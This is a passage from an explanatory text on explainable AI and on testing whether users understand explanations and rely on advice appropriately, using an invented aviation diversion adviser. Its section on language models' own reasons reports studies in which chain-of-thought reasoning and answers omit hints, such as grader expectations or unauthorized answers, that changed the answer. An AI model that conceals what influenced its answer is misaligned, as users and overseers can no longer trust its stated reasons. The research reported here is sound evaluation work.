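| | Wind at landing | Flying time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | −40 | −18 | −58 |
| Airport B | −5 | −27 | −32 |
| B minus A | +35 | −9 | +26 |

The bottom row is a *reward difference explanation*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a shorter version that includes only what is needed to justify the choice. Here the wind alone is enough, because its advantage of 35 outweighs the 9 lost to flying time.

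Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer reward decomposition to saliency maps because the system chooses an action by adding up the separate reward estimates that the explanation shows. But these estimates are predictions, and training can get them wrong. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such explanations on 124 people who were not AI experts, using a simple strategy game. The system had learned to expect heavy penalties for damaging friendly forces even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight participants pointed this out. All eight had seen bar charts of the separate estimates, which made the fault visible, but most people who saw the charts missed it.

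The charts also don't show what in the situation led to each estimate. Anderson and colleagues gave some participants saliency maps to show this. Only the group that saw both the charts and the maps was significantly better than the group that saw neither at describing how the system made decisions.

Users need to see the estimates even if they know the reward for each event. In the version of Pacman that Septon and colleagues used, an ordinary pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. The system trained on these rewards still concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze contained so many of them.

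### Following the consequences of an action

Reward decomposition shows what a system expects to gain but not how its action would lead to that gain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to explain this for a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers first draw a graph of which quantities affect which others. Software then estimates the strength of each link from the system's training experience.

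To answer "why?", the software follows the links from the action to the rewards and reports the beginning and end of the chain. To answer "why not?", it also traces the chain for the rejected action and reports the differences. For example, when asked why the system built supply depots instead of barracks, the software answers that more depots would help to destroy more enemy units and buildings. It gets this answer by comparing the one depot the system had with the three it would have had if barracks had been the better choice.

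The researchers asked 120 people to predict what the system would do next. Those given these explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.53 for those who saw only video of the game. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people learned almost nothing from the video alone. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

The graph only approximates the policy, and the approximation can be poor. Madumal and colleagues found that it correctly predicted the system's next action up to 95 percent of the time in StarCraft II but only 57 percent of the time for a simulated walking robot. Explanations from both graphs would sound equally confident, so developers need to check a graph's accuracy before showing users its explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that doesn't require people to draw the graph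 by hand, although they still have to specify the quantities in it.

Some users may also find it too difficult to follow a chain of events. In the user study for *ACTER* (2024), participants saw simulated car crashes along with earlier actions that would have prevented them. These counterfactual explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

### Showing selected situations

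An operator who supervises a robot every day needs to know how it behaves in general, but can't watch thousands of hours of recordings. In 2018, Amir and Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects a few short scenes. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the software runs the system in simulation and calculates the importance of each situation:

> I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

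On a clear day in cruise, the best action might be worth −20 and the worst −22, a difference of 2. On approach to an airport with a storm nearby, the values might be −30 and −500, a difference of 470. The software keeps the situations with the largest differences and shows each one with the moments before and after it. To avoid filling the summary with nearly identical storms, a variant of the method compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the one with the larger difference.

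Septon and colleagues combined these summaries with reward decomposition and asked participants to identify the priorities of different systems. The reward charts helped more overall, but adding the summaries helped when two priorities were nearly equal.

Two systems can behave alike in the most important situations but very differently the rest of the time. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that their summaries might then look similar even if one system is far more capable. A more serious problem for safety is that the formula uses the system's own estimates. If the invented adviser had never learned that a wet runway is dangerous, it would value landing on one almost the same as going elsewhere. The summary would then leave out the situation the crew most need to see. Developers should add scenes from their own hazard analysis, even if the formula rates those scenes as unimportant.

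### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and it can also work as an agent that looks up information and operates other software. It can explain a choice fluently without a log, a graph or a divided reward. But the explanation is also generated text, and the model could write "B has the longer runway" whether or not the runway affected its choice.

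Many recent models write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model processes it while generating what follows, but it can omit other things that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether an explanation leaves out something that affected the choice by changing a part of the input that shouldn't matter. Suppose a language-model version of the invented adviser recommends A. The developer repeats the request, adding a sentence that says the captain prefers B. If the recommendation changes to B and the stated reasons mention only the runway and the weather, the explanation has left out the effect of the captain's preference.

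*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the main experiments on whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

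Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened in more than 10,000 cases. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 70 percent of these cases overall, ranging from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate also varied greatly with the type of hint.

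| Hint in favor of the wrong answer | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least are also the ones most likely to occur on a flight deck. An adviser might recommend B only because it recommended B ten minutes ago, or because the captain has expressed a preference for it. In either case, the crew would mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

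These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three models, found acknowledgment in 83 percent of cases instead of 70. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 99 and 68 percent. Young also found acknowledgment in 75 percent of cases for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment contributed to the increase. Developers therefore need to test the adviser itself, with influences that occur in actual use, rather than treat a published percentage as a property of the model.

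Users may see even less than the judges did. A keyword search by Young found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5 percent. A pilot with ten seconds to spare will read the answer, so developers have to test it separately from the reasoning.

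The hints in this experiment were all wrong, whereas a captain's preference is usually sensible. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, tests with wrong hints will overstate how often models acknowledge what influenced them in ordinary use.

Larger models do better at a related task, explaining a prediction by naming a change to the input that would alter it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling in model size went with an increase of 12 percentage points in how often the named change did alter the model's prediction. Young, by contrast, found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. The results are compatible, because a model could correctly state that it would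 choose A at 30 knots and still fail to mention that it had followed the captain's preference.

### Statements that users can check

A system's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so developers can require it to support its advice with facts and sources. A display that reads "A: crosswind 34 knots, limit 30" is more useful if it links the first number to the forecast and the second to the airline's manual. The crew can then check both numbers and decide whether they justify flying to B, even if the model actually chose B because the captain preferred it.

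Sources don't show that the wind determined the advice, though, so the developer still has to test the adviser with a lower crosswind. They also don't show what the model left out, such as the storms at B, so the fixed list of safety facts is still necessary.

Developers can also have a program produce the decision instead of the model's free text. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and running the program produces the answer. The program faithfully shows how the system got from the translated question to the answer. The method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, but it is well suited to a flight diversion with numerical limits on wind, fuel and runway length. The model can still mistranslate the question, for instance by comparing the total wind with the crosswind limit, but an engineer can find that mistake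 by reading the program.

When an agent operates other software, a log of its requests provides another way to check what it reports. If the agent reports that it looked up the latest wind at A, the log should contain a request to the weather service, its time and the reply. Ordinary software can compare the agent's message with the log before the crew sees it, and remove the claim or mark it as unsupported if the log has no such request.

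## Testing whether users understand the explanation

An explanation can describe a system accurately and still mislead a pilot. The hypothetical adviser might correctly report that it rejected A because of a 34-knot crosswind, and a pilot might wrongly conclude that it gets live wind readings from the tower. Developers can't discover that mistake by examining the adviser. They have to ask pilots questions that someone who has misunderstood would probably get wrong.

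Many studies of explanation methods don't involve people. According to Zhang and colleagues, early research produced explanations that users could not properly understand or use because it lacked human involvement. Researchers have often assumed that an explanation gives users an accurate *mental model*, an internal picture of how the system works and when it fails. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tests this assumption by examining whether explanations help people identify a system's limits.

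### Planning the test

The plan first states what a pilot must be able to do, specifically enough that someone could fail. "Understands the adviser" is too vague. For the invented adviser, the specification suggests four abilities: predicting its recommendation in a new case, working out which change would reverse a recommendation, noticing when its forecast is too old, and naming a need it doesn't consider.

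Each ability needs a measure, and the planners should choose a main measure before they see any results. If they compare two groups on six unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent significance level, they have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one apparent effect even when the explanation has no effect (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26).

The participants should be pilots who will fly with the adviser, including newly qualified ones and skeptics. Pilots who helped design the adviser already know how it works, so their scores would reveal little about the explanation.

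The planners have to add failures to the scenarios, such as an outdated forecast or a passenger who needs a hospital, and score them separately. If the adviser is wrong in only one diversion out of 40,000, 20 realistic scenarios will almost certainly contain no errors, and a pilot could predict every recommendation by choosing the best airport. The planners shouldn't add too many failures, because pilots who meet one in every second scenario will become more suspicious than they would be in service.

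The comparison group should see the same recommendations without the reasons and get the same amount of training, since extra practice could also improve scores. Each pilot should be tested either with or without explanations, not both, even though this requires more pilots. A pilot who learns from an explanation that the limit is 30 knots will still know it when tested without explanations. If everyone starts without explanations, practice could account for any improvement when they are added.

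Before testing any pilots, the planners write down how many they will test, whose results they will exclude and how they will compare the groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses before each of their experiments on apartment prices. They used a small preliminary study to choose a sample size that would give the first experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between two groups in how far people departed from the model's estimates. Statisticians call this chance the experiment's *power*.

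### Six kinds of question

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists 11 methods for finding out how a person thinks a system works. The questions below are all about the invented adviser, and most of them use methods from that list.

| Measure | Sample question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | D is 12 minutes away and has a 1,950-meter runway. E is 31 minutes away and has a 2,500-meter runway. The wind is light at both. Which will the adviser recommend? | E, because it doesn't assess runways shorter than 2,000 meters |
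| Changed input | In the original diversion, suppose C's runway were 2,100 meters long and C met every other limit. What would the adviser recommend? | C, which is closer than B |
| Planted error | The display reads "B, 27 min. A: crosswind 34 kt, limit 30, forecast 150 min old." Is anything wrong? | Yes, the forecast is past the two-hour limit |
| Explaining back | How would you tell a new colleague how the adviser chooses an airport, and when to doubt it? | Most of the facts on the developer's list, and nothing false |
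| Drawing | Can you draw what the adviser takes into account, with arrows to show what affects what? | A diagram that matches the developer's |
| Freezing the simulator | (With the screens blank) If you wait another 20 minutes before turning, will you reach B before the storms? | No, you will be two minutes late |

In *forward simulation*, pilots predict the adviser's output in a case they haven't seen. A pilot who knew nothing about the adviser would probably predict airport D, which is much closer and may be long enough for the aircraft. If the adviser and a good pilot would choose the same airport, a correct prediction may reflect only the pilot's knowledge of flying. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are and why they made the prediction. This would help identify a pilot who predicted airport E because long runways are safer in general.

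Questions about a *changed input* start from a case the pilot knows. The pilot can already read in the adviser's fuller message that A becomes the choice when the wind is 30 knots or less, so a question about the wind would test only whether the pilot had read the message. To answer the question about C's runway, the pilot has to combine the facts that C is closer than B and that C was ruled out only because of its runway.

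A *planted error* test also needs messages with nothing wrong in them. A pilot who objects to eight out of ten faulty messages has not done well if they also object to seven out of ten sound ones. Some errors should also appear in the middle of a simulated diversion without any question, because asking "Is anything wrong?" prompts the pilot to look for an error, and nobody will do that in flight.

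*Explaining back* produces text that somebody has to score. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's account of cruise control into six statements, and suggest scoring a user's account by the percentage of the expert's statements it contains. If the developer's list for the adviser had six facts and a pilot gave four, the score would be 67 percent. False statements need a separate count, because a pilot who gave the same four facts but wrongly added that the adviser reads live wind data would also score 67 percent, and would be more dangerous. The scorers shouldn't know which pilots saw explanations. This question should also come late in the session, because people learn by explaining things, and pilots who answered it earlier would learn some of what the test is supposed to measure.

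A *drawing* can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to ask about, such as an arrow from the tower's wind report to the adviser. But it takes a long time, and Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people with better diagrams did not make better predictions. They also cite research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method, and suggest that 10 to 12 people are enough for the slower methods.

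*Freezing the simulator* tests pilots while they are busy. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the 1980s, the experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The participants answer questions on each of the three levels of situation awareness, and the experimenter compares their answers with the simulator's records. In the invented diversion, a pilot might have to recall the crosswind at A, explain why the adviser rejected A, and work out whether there is time to wait. Wrongly thinking there are 20 minutes to spare is more serious than forgetting the exact crosswind, which may not matter because pilots have little reason to memorize a number that is on the screen.

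### What ratings can show

Hoffman and colleagues also provide questionnaires that researchers can use as they are. A journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), covers the same kinds of measures.

| Questionnaire | Who answers, and when | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Independent experts, with yes or no, apart from any use of the system | Whether the explanation helps them understand and use the system, is satisfying, detailed and complete enough, and shows how reliable and trustworthy the system is |
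| Satisfaction scale | Users who have worked with the system; eight statements, each rated from 1 to 5 | Whether they understand the system from the explanation, and find it satisfying, detailed enough, complete, practical, useful for their goals, and informative about the system's accuracy and when to trust it |
| Trust scale | Users with considerable experience, preferably several times; eight statements, each rated from 1 to 5 | Whether the system is predictable, reliable, fast and better than a novice, and whether they feel confident in it, safe relying on it, wary of it and happy to use it |
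| Curiosity checklist | Users, whenever they request an explanation | Why they asked, for example because the system surprised them or because they want to know what it will do next |

There is little evidence for the satisfaction scale. Thirty-five people at a meeting of AI researchers judged how essential its statements were, and their agreement was reasonably high. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good explanations of things such as cruise control and deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. At most, this suggests that people can recognize a deliberately bad explanation, and it doesn't show that satisfied people have understood more.

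A higher score on the trust scale isn't always better, either. One statement on the scale is that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. A pilot who understands that the invented adviser works from forecasts should disagree with it.

The wording of a question about understanding can also mislead. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. A pilot who agrees with "I understand how the adviser works" may mean only that they know how to operate it, such as which button shows more detail.

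Ratings are still worth collecting. Pilots can reliably report that a phrase irritates them, that they wouldn't open the second screen, or that they don't want the adviser on their flight deck. Developers should know this before the adviser enters service.

### An invented trial with 24 pilots

Suppose that 24 airline pilots take a forward simulation test. Twelve of them, chosen at random, get explanations and the other 12 don't. After training, the pilots predict which of two airports the adviser will recommend in each of 20 new scenarios. Those who get explanations make an average of 14.4 correct predictions, and the others make 11.0. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, is 3 in both groups.

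The difference is 3.4 scenarios, and its 95 percent confidence interval is

> 3.4 ± 2.07 × 3 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 3.4 ± 2.5

The figure of 2.07 comes from the *t* distribution for two groups of 12. The interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.9 scenarios out of 20, so the explanations probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Guessing would give an average of 10, so the pilots without explanations had learned little or nothing about the adviser from its recommendations.

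The analysis should treat each group as 12 pilots rather than 240 answers, because answers from the same pilot are not independent. A pilot who believes that the adviser reads live wind data will repeat the same mistake. Counting every answer separately would wrongly narrow the interval to about 1.7 to 5.1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a similar problem, since some people might consistently guess high, so they used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants.

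The planners might have wanted to detect a smaller gain, of two scenarios. For 80 percent power, the number of pilots needed in each group is

> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 35.3

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to the power. The trial would need about 36 pilots per group, or 72 in all. With only 12 per group, it would detect a true gain of two scenarios about one time in three, so a small trial that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't work. Detecting a gain of one scenario would take about 142 pilots per group, four times the 36 needed to detect a gain of two.

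Even a clear gain in the total can hide a failure. Suppose the adviser gave good advice in 14 of the 20 scenarios and bad advice in the other six.

| Average correct predictions | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 sound recommendations | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 6 bad recommendations | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Total | 14.4 | 11.0 |

All the improvement came from the cases where the adviser was right. In the other six cases, both groups scored below the three correct answers expected from guessing, because they expected its advice to be sensible. An airline that saw only the total scores would conclude that its pilots understood the adviser, when they did not know how it fails.

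### People overrate their own understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil tested people's understanding of everyday objects in a 2002 study. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

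Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money on a website where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The website shaded each fact about the borrower red or blue according to its Shapley value. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. Both groups rated their understanding on a seven-point scale at each stage.

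| Average rating out of 7 | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better, but on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly. Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85, and guessing would have averaged 1.86. Taking the test did not make participants doubt their understanding. The online participants substantially lowered their ratings of their own understanding only when they saw their results, and these final ratings were lower than the ones they gave before seeing any explanation.

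Discouragement may explain part of that last drop, since three out of eight looks like a failing grade however hard the questions are. The test was hard because participants had to place a borrower's risk in one of five ranges in six of the questions, and the model combined 100 decision trees. But discouragement doesn't explain the low scores themselves.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present. Participants with a moderator spent about 11 minutes writing, while the others spent less than seven, so writing an explanation may correct overconfidence only in people who make an effort. Most participants in both groups agreed that the whole procedure had helped them judge how well they understood. An airline could use the procedure in training by having pilots predict the adviser's recommendations and then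 showing them which predictions were wrong.

Letting users request explanations may make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI system. Similarly, a pilot who can ask an AI adviser for its reasons at any time might feel no need to learn the adviser's limits.

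### An easier task in place of the real one

Forward simulation is a *proxy task*, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. Pilots have to decide where to land, and they don't need to predict what an adviser will recommend because they can read it on the screen.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In one online experiment, 183 people looked at 24 photographs of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that fat made up more than a certain share of the meal's nutrients. For half of the meals, the explanation showed photographs of similar meals, and for the other half it listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. In a second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's recommendations and both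 types of explanation.

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the photographs (62 percent to 38), while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists (63 percent to 37) and trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, the people making their own decisions gave the right answer 63 percent of the time with photographs and only 48 percent with ingredient lists.

The prediction task did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the AI's answer correctly 64 percent of the time with either type of explanation. When the explanations contained errors, people were correct only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The participants knew the true fat content, so many of them probably predicted the right answer instead of the AI's answer, like the pilots in the invented trial.

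Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can ignore the explanation and accept the advice when making a decision. They didn't test this directly, and the two experiments differed in who took part and how much they were paid. However, they repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The experiments covered only two types of explanation and one topic, so they can't establish that proxy tasks always mislead. They do show that a developer who chooses between two displays by prediction scores or preferences could choose the one that helps users catch fewer errors.

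Asking people to think aloud can make even a realistic task artificial. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions about meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. A pilot who thinks aloud in a simulator may likewise read the adviser's reasons more carefully than a pilot on an ordinary flight.

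### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the model's largest errors. Details of the experiments suggest that the prediction task may have contributed to this worse correction.

The most revealing apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model adjusted for the odd layout, and they guessed that its estimate would be lower than it was. Although this guess showed that they had misunderstood the model, they could still see it when they gave their final estimate of the price, and it may have pulled that estimate down toward a sensible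 figure. People who could see the formula predicted the model's high estimate more accurately, and their own final estimates may have stayed close to it.

The result held in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown a formula were no worse at correcting the model's errors. In the fourth, which tested a note about odd layouts, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict the model's output. Among participants who didn't get the note, those shown the formula again did worse, so having to predict the output can't be the whole cause of the disadvantage.

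Planners should still keep the two tasks apart, because predicting the adviser's recommendation immediately before choosing an airport may influence a pilot's choice. It is safer to use different scenarios for the two tasks, or to have pilots make all their decisions first.

A readable model can still be hard to predict. People who saw a formula with all eight features predicted the model less accurately than any other group, including those who saw no formula. A developer who replaces a black box with a list of rules has to test whether pilots can use the list, as with any other explanation.

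### Online participants and language models

Most participants in the experiments on loans, meals and apartments worked online for a few dollars, and none were professionals doing their own jobs. The results are therefore better evidence of how a test can go wrong than of how pilots would score. Pilots know far more about diversions than most people know about lending, so they might notice a bad recommendation without understanding the adviser. They also have more reason to pay attention, but less time. Developers can use online participants to find confusing wording cheaply, but they need to test with pilots to learn what pilots will understand.

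Developers could test the adviser's explanations even more cheaply by having a language model read them and answer the same 20 questions. If it got them wrong, the explanations might be ambiguous or lack a necessary fact, and the developers could fix that before any pilot saw them. If it answered correctly, they would know only that the text contained enough information to work out the answers. Pilots might still misunderstand it, because they have to read the message while flying an aircraft and talking to a controller, and they may have spent ten years with a different adviser that did use live wind.

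Developers could also tell the model to answer as a pilot would, mistakes included, but they would have to test real pilots to know whether it made the same mistakes. Simulating more pilots would not remove that need. With 1,000 in each group, the interval around a difference of 3.4 would shrink from 2.5 on either side to less than 0.3, but the result would still describe only how a language model behaves when it imitates a pilot.

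## Testing whether users accept good advice and reject bad advice

The apartment experiments suggest that a pilot who can predict the adviser's recommendation may still follow it when it is for the wrong airport. Developers therefore also have to test for appropriate reliance, which means checking whether users accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The two need separate scores because a pilot can do perfectly on one of them by accepting or rejecting everything.

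### Recording the answer before and after the advice

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the basic procedure to studies of human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. To find out what the advice changes, researchers record the user's answer before and after the user sees it. If the answer is a number, such as the fuel left on landing, they can measure how far it moves toward the advice.

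Suppose two groups of crews each handle 100 simulated diversions, with an AI adviser that recommends the right airport in 80 cases and the wrong one in 20. Each diversion offers only two airports, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
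| Correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

The crews' first answers show how much of this the advice caused. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that cover only the cases where the user and the system disagree at first:

> relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that users corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
>
> relative self-reliance = right first answers that users kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

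Suppose that in both groups, the crews' first answer was right in 60 of the 80 cases with right advice and in 14 of the 20 with wrong advice, and that no crew abandoned an answer the adviser agreed with. After right advice, crews without explanations corrected 8 of their 20 mistakes and crews with explanations corrected 16, so relative AI reliance rose from 40 to 80 percent. But after wrong advice, crews without explanations kept 12 of their 14 right answers and crews with explanations kept only 8, so relative self-reliance fell from 86 to 57 percent. In the other six cases with wrong advice, the crew had already made the same mistake as the adviser, and the advice confirmed it.

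A single measure, such as the *switch fraction* (the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the advice), would hide this. It would rise from 29 to 65 percent (10 of 34 to 22 of 34), which shows only that explanations made crews change their minds more often. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a study with real participants in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

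Researchers haven't agreed on how to classify users' responses to advice. If the user and the system are both wrong at first and the user then finds the right answer, one scheme listed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classifies that as appropriate reliance, another classifies it as beneficial under-reliance, and a third leaves it out.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object more fundamentally to judging reliance by the outcome of a case. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI system 99.999 percent, an unsure person should follow the system, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if the user accepts advice whenever the system is more likely than the user to be right. Test planners can meet much of this objection by making each error detectable. For example, if the adviser relies on an outdated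 forecast, the crew should be able to get the current wind from the tower, so that accepting the advice reflects a failure to check rather than bad luck.

### When more correct decisions cost more

The invented crews made four more correct decisions with explanations. But suppose a needless rejection does one unit of harm, such as a short delay, and accepting wrong advice does ten. The total harm is then 12 + 8 × 10 = 92 without explanations and 4 + 12 × 10 = 124 with them. The explanations prevented eight needless rejections but led crews to accept four more wrong recommendations, so they increase total harm if accepting wrong advice is more than twice as harmful as a needless rejection.

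*Signal detection theory* can help show whether the explanations made crews better at judging the advice or only more willing to accept it. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory to describe how people detect faint signals, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Applied to advice, it assumes that each recommendation seems sound to the crew to some degree. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. The crew accepts a recommendation if it seems sound enough to pass a certain threshold.

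*Sensitivity* is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow normal curves with the same spread,

> sensitivity = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Without explanations, the crews accepted 85 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice, which gives 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29. With explanations, they accepted 95 and 60 percent, which gives 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the threshold for acceptance, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, fell from −0.39 to −0.95. If the explanations had only lowered the threshold, crews that accepted 76 right recommendations would have accepted about 13 wrong ones instead of 12. Nearly all of the change therefore came from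 a greater willingness to accept advice.

A real test with these numbers would be inconclusive. With only 20 wrong recommendations per group, the 95 percent confidence interval around the gain of 0.10 would extend about 1.0 in each direction. Measuring sensitivity well requires many more wrong recommendations.

They should then calculate the total harm using the error rate they expect in service. Suppose the adviser is wrong in 1 percent of 1,000 diversions and crews accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. The explanations would reduce needless rejections from about 149 to 50 and increase wrong acceptances from 4 to 6. With each wrong acceptance still counted as ten units of harm, the total would fall from 189 to 110. With these acceptance rates and weights, explanations reduce total harm if the adviser is wrong in fewer than about one case in 21. This is only a rough guide,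 since crews that seldom see errors may accept a larger share of them, and an error that could destroy an aircraft is far worse than ten short delays.

### What happens in real experiments

Early studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions. But the AI systems in them were usually much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people accept more advice would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions.

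Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a convincing phrase, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. People judging beer reviews were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the words behind its answer. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and on the beer reviews and logic questions it reduced accuracy when the AI's answer was wrong.

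The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on the reviews were obvious to people.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a real experiment similar to the invented trial. 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was correct for 75 percent of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants rejected 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, sensitivity was 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, so participants could barely distinguish correct advice from wrong advice in either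 case.

Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, people accepted the overall advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement did not change people's decisions. A crew could similarly take agreement between two weather forecasts as a sign that they are right, even if both come from the same source.

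Participants who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments made more correct decisions than those who saw neither, 66.9 percent compared with 61.8. They made fewer needless rejections (17.0 per 100 decisions compared with 24.2) but more wrong acceptances (16.1 compared with 14.1). If a wrong acceptance does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, their errors did more harm in total, 178 units per 100 decisions compared with 165. Both groups would have made more correct decisions, 75 percent, by accepting every recommendation.

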